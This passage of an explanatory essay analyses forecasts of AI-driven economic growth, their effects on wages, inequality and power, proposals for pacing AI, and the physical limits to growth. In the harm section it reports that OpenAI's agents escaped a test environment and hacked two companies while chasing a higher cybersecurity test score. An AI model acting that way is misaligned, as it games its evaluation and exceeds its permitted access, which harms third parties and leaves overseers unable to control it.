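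One of several changes Coey suggests to the model is to let companies aim their research at the weak links, the tasks that hold everything else back. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage, whereas real inventors have the most to gain from improving the weak links. The criticism is sound, but its effect is hard to judge. Companies have always wanted to automate their most expensive tasks, so the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects that incentive. Aiming research would speed up growth only if AI made the weak links easier to automate than they have been until now.

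He also proposes adding "digital workers", AI systems whose number grows with investment. In the model, these would be another kind of machine. They would accumulate faster than factories, but would help with the weak links only if they could do those tasks. His suggestion that AI could change how research works, by helping scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, is more promising. Jones and Tonetti base their figures for this on past research by people. If ideas got harder to find more slowly than in the past, the "third of a percent" in the feedback loop would rise, and Φ would soon increase from 0.95 to one.

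In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), the blogger Peter McCluskey predicts much faster growth, of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He accepts most of the model but expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, while the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. He believes this difference in timing accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

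A calculation with the model's own numbers supports him. Suppose machines can do every task from 2030. At first they produce 40 cents of output a year for each dollar invested in them, 5 percent wear out each year, and people invest a fifth of output, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. If the machines also improve by 10 percent a year, roughly the pace of the computer industry, growth starts at 13 percent and passes 30 percent in 2041. The elasticity between human and machine tasks does not affect this calculation, because no human tasks remain.

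The date is the weak part of McCluskey's forecast. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that to fall to 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, some 20 times the historical rate. In support of his forecast, McCluskey says AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show the effects. He also cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and expects the same trend in physical work.

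METR's trend is strong for software but is based on very little physical work, where Jones's example of driverless cars suggests progress can be slow. They finished a desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still being rolled out. Driving is only one task, and it has a huge market and heavy investment. If learning transfers between tasks as well as McCluskey expects, a general-purpose robot would not need 20 years for each new task, but the case for 2030 requires learning to transfer to nearly every task at once.

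Even if machines replaced human labour, other weak links would remain, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next. The same formula applies to any scarce input, so a low elasticity of substitution between energy and machines would slow growth just as a low elasticity between people and machines does now.

### Labour now and land before 1800

The economy has replaced a scarce and essential input once before, when coal replaced much of what England's fields and forests had supplied. An economist in 1760 who projected the future from the previous 500 years would have had little reason to expect this change.

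Labour is now in a similar position to land. It receives more than half of income, and its supply grows slowly whatever people are willing to pay. If AI does for labour what coal did for land, estimates based on the last 70 years could be as misleading as that economist's would have been. Jones and Tonetti's model partly allows for this, because machines in it can take over any number of tasks. But they base the pace of automation on a period when machines replaced people gradually.

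The analogy is weaker as evidence for explosive growth. Once land mattered less, English productivity growth took a century to rise from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year. It remained modest partly because the next scarce input, people, still increased only slowly. Labour also has far more varied uses than land. Coal could replace woodland because both supplied heat, but no single product can do the work of nurses, electricians and managers unless AI turns out to be as general as McCluskey expects.

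Bouscasse and colleagues inferred that land was losing importance because rents rose so little while everything else grew. A similar sign for labour today would be a falling share of wages in the cost of producing AI, including the cost of chip factories, power stations, data centres and the companies that write the programs. If AI can grow without many more workers, the sector could keep expanding even while the rest of the economy needs people, but labour will continue to limit it if every doubling of AI needs many more builders and engineers. The national labour share is a poorer guide, because it also falls when profits rise for other reasons.

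### Which assumptions matter most

| Forecast | Work that machines can do | Elasticity between tasks | Feedback through research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A small set of tasks, more cheaply | Little effect on small gains | None | Under 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 0.5 | Very small | 15 percent growth in 2030 |
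| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 1.7 percent of remaining human tasks a year, rising slowly | 0.3 | Just below the explosive level | About 2.5 percent growth by 2075 |
| Jones, Moore's Law Everywhere | About 4 percent a year at first | Low | Explosive | 13 percent growth in 2040 |
| McCluskey | Everything the economy needs by about 2030 | Irrelevant once labour is no longer scarce | Strong | At least 30 percent growth by 2040 |

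The largest differences among these forecasts come from how fast they assume machines take over the remaining human tasks. If machines take over 1.7 percent of those tasks each year, half remain after about 41 years, compared with about 17 years at 4 percent. The elasticity determines how much the tasks still left to people hold back output. It matters most when few such tasks remain, and economists have no data from such an economy. Assumptions about research make very little difference by 2030 and matter most over several decades.

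The rate of automation is the easiest of these quantities to observe as it changes. Jones and Tonetti's figures show it steady at around 2 percent a year since 1950, with a slight slowdown after 2000. It has risen substantially in software. If a careful count for the years since 2023 found a similar rise in construction, nursing and retail, the faster simulations would deserve much more weight.

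## What 3, 10 or 30 percent growth a year would do to society

Economists disagree about how fast AI will make the economy grow, but arithmetic and precedent show much of what each growth rate would mean. An economy that grows 2 to 3 percent a year becomes 1.2 to 1.3 times as large in a decade. At 10 percent a year it becomes 2.6 times as large, and at 30 percent it becomes 13.8 times as large. At 2 percent, growing that much takes about 133 years.

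### Rapid progress in AI with growth of 2 to 3 percent

AI could keep improving quickly while economic growth stays in its usual range, as growth did through decades of progress in computing. If the US economy grew by 3 percent a year instead of 2, its annual output would be about $3.9 trillion higher after a decade, but few people would see that as a break with the past.

Particular jobs could change much more than the average. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. He attributes this to weak links, because radiologists do more than read scans.

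Suppose a radiologist spends 45 minutes reading each patient's scans and 15 minutes talking to the patient and other doctors, and so handles eight patients a day. If AI does all the reading, the radiologist can handle 32 a day. If the cheaper service attracts five times as many patients, hospitals need a quarter more radiologists and have to pay more to hire them. If it attracts only twice as many patients, hospitals need half as many radiologists as before.

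Once machines can do every part of a job, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. Jones therefore expects wages to fall in fully automated jobs, such as driving for Uber, where a driverless car does the whole job. He says wages can rise when machines automate only three quarters of a job's tasks.

In the modest scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their middle scenario, growth averages about 4 percent a year and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 percent. Knowledge workers' wages stagnate while other workers' wages rise, according to 鲍 in *Anthropic又发文*.

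### Why harm could come before growth

AI could do harm even if growth stayed slow. Jones argues that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while bringing the harms forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that writes software better than any person might add little to GDP, yet a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). American productivity growth that year was close to its long-run average.

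Attackers face weak links too. Someone who uses AI to design a virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to grow it. Jones's argument is therefore most convincing for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

Jones also estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills people on a large scale. US government agencies judge safety rules by how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death, and a typical value is $10 million per life saved. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. The estimate excludes any value for future generations.

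This is the value of removing the risk completely, and Jones acknowledges that it leaves out whether the spending would work. He considers a smaller sum easy to justify: $100 billion a year, or about $290 per American. At $10 million per life, that is worth spending if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, or about one in 34,000. AI companies have too little reason to spend this much, because most of the people at risk are not their customers or shareholders. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety.

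### Ten percent growth in China

China is the nearest precedent for a decade of 10 percent growth. After 1978, its government let farming families sell part of their harvest and opened the country to private business and foreign trade. By official figures, the economy grew 9.9 percent a year until 2010, to about 20 times its 1978 size.

The share of people living in towns and cities rose from 18 to 50 percent. By 2010, 242 million people from the countryside had jobs outside farming, and 153 million of them had left their home township to work. The World Bank estimates that the number of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by almost 800 million over four decades.

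Inequality in China rose steeply as the economy grew. In *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China*, Piketty, Yang and Zucman (2019) estimate that the richest tenth's share of income rose from 27 percent in 1978 to 41 percent in 2015, while the poorer half's share fell from 27 to 15 percent. They also estimate that average income per adult grew by 6.2 percent a year, which is less than official figures suggest. At that rate, average income rose about ninefold over the period, so the poorer half still had about five times as much income as before.

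Chinese institutions changed more slowly than people's lives. Access to schools and welfare depended on where a family was registered, so many migrants left their children behind. In 2010 about 61 million rural children were living apart from at least one parent. State companies laid off some 30 million workers around the turn of the century. Rapid growth also required heavy investment, and the share of output that households consumed fell from about half in the early 1980s to little more than a third in 2010.

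China is an imperfect guide to growth driven by AI. It could copy technology other countries had already invented, and it could sell to a world growing more slowly. Frontier economies would need new inventions to grow at that rate, and they could not all rely on exports.

The larger difference is that Chinese factories still had to hire people when they copied foreign designs, and wages rose quickly as the countryside ran short of spare workers. If AI produced the same growth by replacing workers, wages might rise more slowly than output, as they did in Britain during Engels' pause, or they might fall.

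### Wages when machines take over more tasks

The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues shows how little of rapid growth might reach workers. In the dollar projections that Brown (2026) gives for it in *How AI might reshape the economy*, US GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in January 2030, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group therefore earn $20.0 trillion, about the same as the $20.1 trillion they would have earned without AI, while capital owners' income is about 80 percent higher than it would have been. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

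Workers might do better if growth lasted longer or automation were slower. A simple equation for an economy made up of many tasks shows what decides this:

wage = (h × output per worker)^(1/σ)

Here h is the share of tasks that people still do, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In this version, neither people nor machines get better at individual tasks. Wages rise if output per worker grows faster than h shrinks.

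Suppose machines take over half of the remaining human tasks in a decade, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. Wages then rise by 68 percent over the decade if output per worker grows 10 percent a year, but fall by 55 percent if it grows only 3 percent a year. Although automation is the same in both cases, faster growth leaves people with more capital to put the machines to work, and plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

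In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe the effect on wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), they mean AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do more complex tasks as technology improves. If people can always move on to more complex tasks and machines advance slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse when machines reach it.

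They simulate full automation after 20 years and after five. Wages can start falling even before full automation if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers then crowd into the few remaining tasks. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, could make the fall worse by holding back growth and taking a larger share of income.

In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model, described in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), machines eventually do all the work that growth requires. People may keep other work, perhaps live performance. Their wages settle at the value of the computing it would take to do their work. If that computing could otherwise produce $60,000 of goods a year, the worker earns about $60,000, however rich the economy becomes.

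Labour's share of income then falls towards zero even though wages don't. If the share starts at 50 percent and total pay stays constant, it falls to 19 percent after a decade of 10 percent growth and to less than 4 percent after a decade of 30 percent growth.

Whether workers would be worse off than today depends on how much computing it would take to replace them, which nobody knows. People could keep producing for one another as they do now, which would limit how far their incomes could fall. But they would need land and energy, and the owners of machines might outbid them for both.

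### Who would own the machines

When most income goes to capital, a household's living standard depends mainly on what it owns or what the government gives it. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of household stock market wealth, while the poorer half own about 1 percent.

Rapid growth makes redistribution cheaper relative to output. If the population stayed the same, giving everyone the average income from the start of a decade would take 74 percent of output after ten years of 3 percent growth, 39 percent after ten years at 10 percent, and only 7 percent after ten years at 30 percent. American governments now collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes, so after a decade of 30 percent growth they could easily pay for such an income, and the obstacle would be political.

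The best-known proposal from the AI industry is Sam Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined a world in which the price of everything from housing to education halves every two years. If wages stayed the same, that would raise real incomes by 41 percent a year. He expected the price of labour to fall towards zero, and wanted to tax capital instead:

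- Companies above a certain size would give 2.5 percent of their market value each year to a national fund, paying in shares.
- Owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value each year in cash.
- The fund would pay every adult a yearly dividend in both cash and shares.

Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, so his dividend does not depend on explosive growth. A 2.5 percent tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman reduced this to $13,500 because the tax would lower the value of companies and land.

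The tax on land has the stronger economic case. People can't respond to it by producing less land, and landowners would probably gain if land became one of the last scarce resources. But many homeowners have valuable land and little cash to pay it. The tax on companies is heavier than it looks. If shares return 7 percent a year, the tax takes more than a third of that return, and an investor's stake shrinks by half in about 27 years. Companies might also move abroad, and those not listed on a stock exchange are hard to value.

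American workers' earnings average about $70,000 per adult in the country, so a dividend of $13,500 would also replace only about a fifth of any earnings lost. The dividend could grow with the stock market, but workers might lose their jobs before share prices had risen enough.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page document with similar ideas. It proposed taxing profits from AI, creating a public wealth fund and moving to a four-day week, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the document a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones, but also pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in a political fund that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours, Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports.

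Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has suggested shifting taxes from work to consumption if the labour share falls. At a Harvard event described by 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, he also discussed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. He compared it to a carbon tax because it would discourage firms from automating more than is good for society. A token tax is a blunt way to protect jobs, since it would fall equally on an AI that replaces a nurse and one that helps her. It would also slow growth by making a useful input more expensive.

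### Growth above 30 percent

At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would double every 2.6 years, and much of our experience of government and business would be of little use. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Their forecast is about technology rather than GDP, but growth above 30 percent would almost certainly require such progress.

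In one thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

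MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about faster growth because people would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just take less time. They compare the mismatch to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The table gives the size of the economy at the end of several familiar periods, as a multiple of its size at the start.

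| Period | 3 percent growth | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre (2 years) | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Between US presidential elections (4 years) | 1.13 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Schooling (13 years) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Working life (40 years) | 3.3 | 45 | 36,000 |

Some of these periods could be shorter. AI can already draft laws and analyse evidence quickly, and governments can change their own timetables. During the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring 15 days' public notice. A legislature could shorten the notice period, but its purpose is to give outsiders time to object.

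Biological processes are harder to speed up. A trial measuring five-year survival takes at least five years unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival. Children also need years to grow up. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would become 30 times as large while a child went through school, so teachers could hardly prepare pupils for particular jobs.

Slow processes would also hold back technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are expensive. New drugs would still have to wait for regulatory approval. The greatest mismatch would therefore come in areas where nobody needs permission or a new factory, such as cyberattacks, persuasion and financial trading. Governments would have fewer decisions to rush, but the remaining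 ones are among the most dangerous.

Financial contracts would come under strain too. In a standard model of saving:

interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption

Interest rates here are adjusted for inflation, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be 14 times as rich in ten years have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them much higher interest. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is one, the interest rate is 4 percent when consumption grows by 3 percent a year, and 31 percent when it grows by 30 percent. That increase would cut the value of a bond that pays $100 a year forever from $2,500 to about $320. Governments could afford higher interest because their tax revenue would also grow, but people with their savings in long-term bonds would lose most of their money.

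### Concentration of power

Small differences in timing would matter much more at faster growth rates. A country growing 30 percent a year would overtake a rival four times its size growing 3 percent in about six years. If China grows 10 percent a year and America 3, as in the recent past, closing the same fourfold gap takes about 21 years, which leaves more time to negotiate and to copy the leader's technology.

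A country can have military power without a large economy. By Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth. Two decades later, Britain won the First Opium War with steamships and better guns. A large lead in AI could likewise give a country or company military power long before its economic output grew much, so this danger exists at every growth rate.

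Power could also become concentrated within countries. Rulers have always needed people to fight, collect taxes and run offices, and those people can refuse. Machines that did this work would remove that check. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that countries should build strong institutions before the money arrives.

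There is a little direct evidence that better AI gives its owners an advantage. McCrory said that in Anthropic's tests, stronger models got better terms when negotiating with weaker ones, and that people did not notice the imbalance. If AI agents handled most deals in a market, owners of the best models could gain at everyone else's expense without breaking any rules.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many people. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, but also warns against a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions. Spreading powerful AI widely reduces the risk of concentrated control but increases the risk of such harm, and no country has yet found a reliable way to prevent both.

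### Slowing AI on purpose

Several AI companies now argue that capability is rising too fast for safety work to keep up. Each would lose customers to the others if it slowed down alone, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to coordinate a global pause.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something milder in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm have time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation, including independent evaluators working inside AI companies and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because it would hold back AI's benefits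 and authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep humans in control while AI continues to improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

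To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always one in eight, the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8. If p is always one half, the perplexity is 2.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

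Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. One is that loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

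Companies could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's data support the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company's loss scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Loss still has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because loss falls when companies find more efficient methods as well as when they buy more chips. A combination of measures, as Kaplan suggests, would be harder to game than any one of them.

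Even with better measures, the question of who should set the pace would remain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown could help the leader keep its lead. That is a good reason for public rules and independent inspectors, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

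Delaying AI would also mean lost income. Suppose AI is about to raise growth from 3 to 10 percent, and a slowdown postpones this by a year. Output in every later year is then about 6 percent lower than it would have been, and over two decades the loss adds up to about 1.3 years' income. At the value Jones uses for a life, the delay is worth this loss if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least about 1.2 percentage points. The reduction would have to be larger if AI would also bring life-saving medical advances.

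### Whether growth is the right aim

Some economists think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this view, known as post-growth, to AI. They argue that an economy organised around endless growth will produce AI with the same goal, and that companies competing for profit will neglect safety. They also expect greater efficiency to increase total consumption, because people will spend the savings on more goods.

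They propose caps on the use of natural resources and more shared ownership of AI. They prefer AI tools directed by people over agents that act on their own. An economy would aim to produce enough to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits, rather than to maximise output.

Their case rests partly on the claim that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. The evidence on this is mixed. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans, but levelled off among the least happy fifth. Each doubling of income added about the same amount of happiness, which implies that another $1,000 does far more for a poor family than for a rich one. China's growth after 1978 did a great deal of good because so many people started out poor, whereas O'Neill and colleagues aim their criticism at wealthy countries.

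If countries gave up growth as a goal, their governments would still have military reasons to race to build advanced AI. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without a profit motive. But post-growth advocates are right that a growth target is a poor guide to AI policy. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows 15 percent a year while workers as a group gain nothing from AI.

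## How long exponential growth could physically continue

Nothing physical can grow exponentially forever. Predicting when growth will stop is harder, because its early record contains very little information about where it will end.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

Epidemics, animal populations and sales of new products often grow exponentially at first and then level off, so that a graph of their size looks like a stretched S. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

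growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the size, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost one and growth is nearly exponential. When y reaches half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has halved. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
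|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |

After ten years, the curve with the low ceiling is only 3 percent below the one with no ceiling, a difference that ordinary measurement errors could hide. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that early data determine the growth rate k but barely constrain the ceiling L. Some S-curves show no early sign of slowing, including one of their examples that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling.

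Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to predict that growth will end sooner than it does. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted about 14 million Covid infections worldwide, and the count later passed ten times that number. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse.

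The clearest sign of a ceiling is a percentage growth rate that keeps falling for longer than chance can explain. This sign was visible in world population growth from 1968, decades before the total fell below the Doomsday curve. But a slowdown in one technology can end when another replaces it, as vacuum tubes replaced relays. It therefore helps to have evidence of the ceiling besides the growth rate. Physicists know the size of an atom, which limits how small electronic components can be, but nobody had comparable knowledge of how much oil companies would be able to extract.

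### How small and efficient chips can get

On chips made with a 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, take 2.5 nanometres as the lower limit for this spacing, which is the width of five repeating units of a silicon crystal at about 0.5 nanometres each. Shrinking the spacing that far in both directions would fit about 370 times as many transistors on a flat chip. That is 8.5 doublings, or 17 years at the pace of Moore's law. In its 2022 roadmap, the chip industry expected the spacing to shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. Chipmakers could also stack transistors in layers, but then they would have to remove more heat from the same area.

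Heat has a limit of its own, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to zero whether it was a zero or a one before. Two possible states become one, and thermodynamics requires the computer to pass the lost information to its surroundings as heat. The least possible amount is:

energy = k × T × ln 2

In this formula k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

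Switching in present chips takes about a million times the minimum energy physically required, according to Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings of energy efficiency, or about 41 years at the pace reported for the best AI chips in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Ordinary chips will stop becoming more energy-efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit. A switch that used so little energy would flip at random from the jostling of its atoms, so a reliable one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, probably more than the transistors use. The charge needed per millimetre of wire has hardly changed in 15 years.

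Ho and colleagues add the two costs together:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²)

They give each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers, and draw values at random thousands of times. Their central estimate is that chips can become 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, those 7.7 doublings would take until about 2038. The typical error is a factor of five either way, which would move the date to 2033 or 2043. Even at this limit, a 4-bit operation would use about 70,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit.

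Progress may slow sooner. In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) interpret the industry's roadmaps as showing only a twofold gain per logic gate over the next dozen years, because a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch reliably. They work at Vaire Computing, which is developing an alternative and could benefit from a pessimistic forecast, but the roadmaps are public, so others can check their interpretation.

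If chips stopped becoming more efficient, the cost of electricity would eventually limit how far the price of computing could fall. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and 207 times as efficient, the same computing would cost about 2,300 times less. That is 11 more doublings of computing per dollar, which would take 19 years at the recent pace of one every 1.7 years. Any further gains would need cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

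### Reversible computing

An ordinary chip charges a wire or gate from its power supply and later dumps the charge as heat. A reversible chip would return most of that charge to the supply. To do this, engineers raise and lower the voltage gradually, so that current flows gently:

energy lost, ordinary switching = ½ × C × V²

energy lost, gradual switching = (R × C / t) × C × V²

C is the capacitance, V is the voltage, R is the resistance and t is the time the change takes. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth, until leakage outweighs the saving.

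The logic must also be reversible. If a gate erases a bit, the circuit has no path for recovering the charge, and Thornton points out that it then loses the full switching energy rather than Landauer's much smaller minimum. The chip must therefore keep enough information to run each step backwards. This requires extra circuits, and most designs also carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

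Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use of reversible computing, because AI calculations can run in parallel on many slow chips. Ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would do the same work for about a tenth of the energy. At 2023 prices, however, a buyer would spend $270,000 on extra chips to save $2,700 of electricity per H100. This is worthwhile only if chips become far cheaper or no more power is available.

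Reversible computing is also at an early stage. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip, Ice River, that used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The potential savings are much larger, since Frank (2005) knew of no lower limit on the energy of a reversible computation when he wrote *Nanocomputing Technology Requirements*.

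### Energy, heat and atoms

The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, looked for the limits of the whole economy. The world uses nearly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, 8,700 times as much. If energy use grows at a rate g, the two become equal after:

years = ln(8,700) / ln(1 + g)

At 2.3 percent a year, this takes about 400 years. Murphy chose that rate because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. It is slightly above the recent world average and below the 2.9 percent that *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, gives for the United States since 1650. After about 1,300 years, people would need the entire output of the Sun, and 1,100 years later that of every star in the Milky Way. The last step is impossible because light takes far longer than 1,100 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy uses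 the calculation to show that growth in energy use must stop, and does not predict that it will come near these limits.

The Earth would overheat first. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or a data centre. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more:

T = [(absorbed sunlight + waste heat) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

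T is the surface temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Sunlight and waste heat are in watts per square metre of the Earth's cross-section, and the 33 degrees roughly account for greenhouse gases. Waste heat is now about 1/6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and warms the planet far less than greenhouse gases do. The table shows how long waste heat would stay small if energy use grew as fast as output.

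| Growth per year | Waste heat warms the Earth by 3°C | Energy use equals all sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 percent | 250 years | 400 years |
| 3 percent | 190 years | 310 years |
| 10 percent | 60 years | 95 years |
| 30 percent | 22 years | 35 years |

Murphy's equation leaves out clouds and the extra water vapour in warmer air. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) used results from detailed climate models and found that growth of 2.3 percent a year would make the planet uninhabitable in about 300 years. Solar panels add less heat than other sources because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but panels on Earth can't collect more sunlight than the Earth receives. Moving power stations and heavy industry into space would avoid the problem.

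The rows for rapid growth are less realistic because construction of new energy supply would fall behind long before the oceans warmed. Growth of 30 percent would require about 6 terawatts of new supply in the first year, more than 100 times what AI is expected to add by 2030.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about matter in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grows 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it becomes about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as it is today. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth of 100 percent a year would reach the same point in about 250 years. Karnofsky concludes that today's growth is a brief phase, which could end in stagnation, collapse or a burst of much faster growth that soon reaches its limits.

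### Can value grow without energy or matter?

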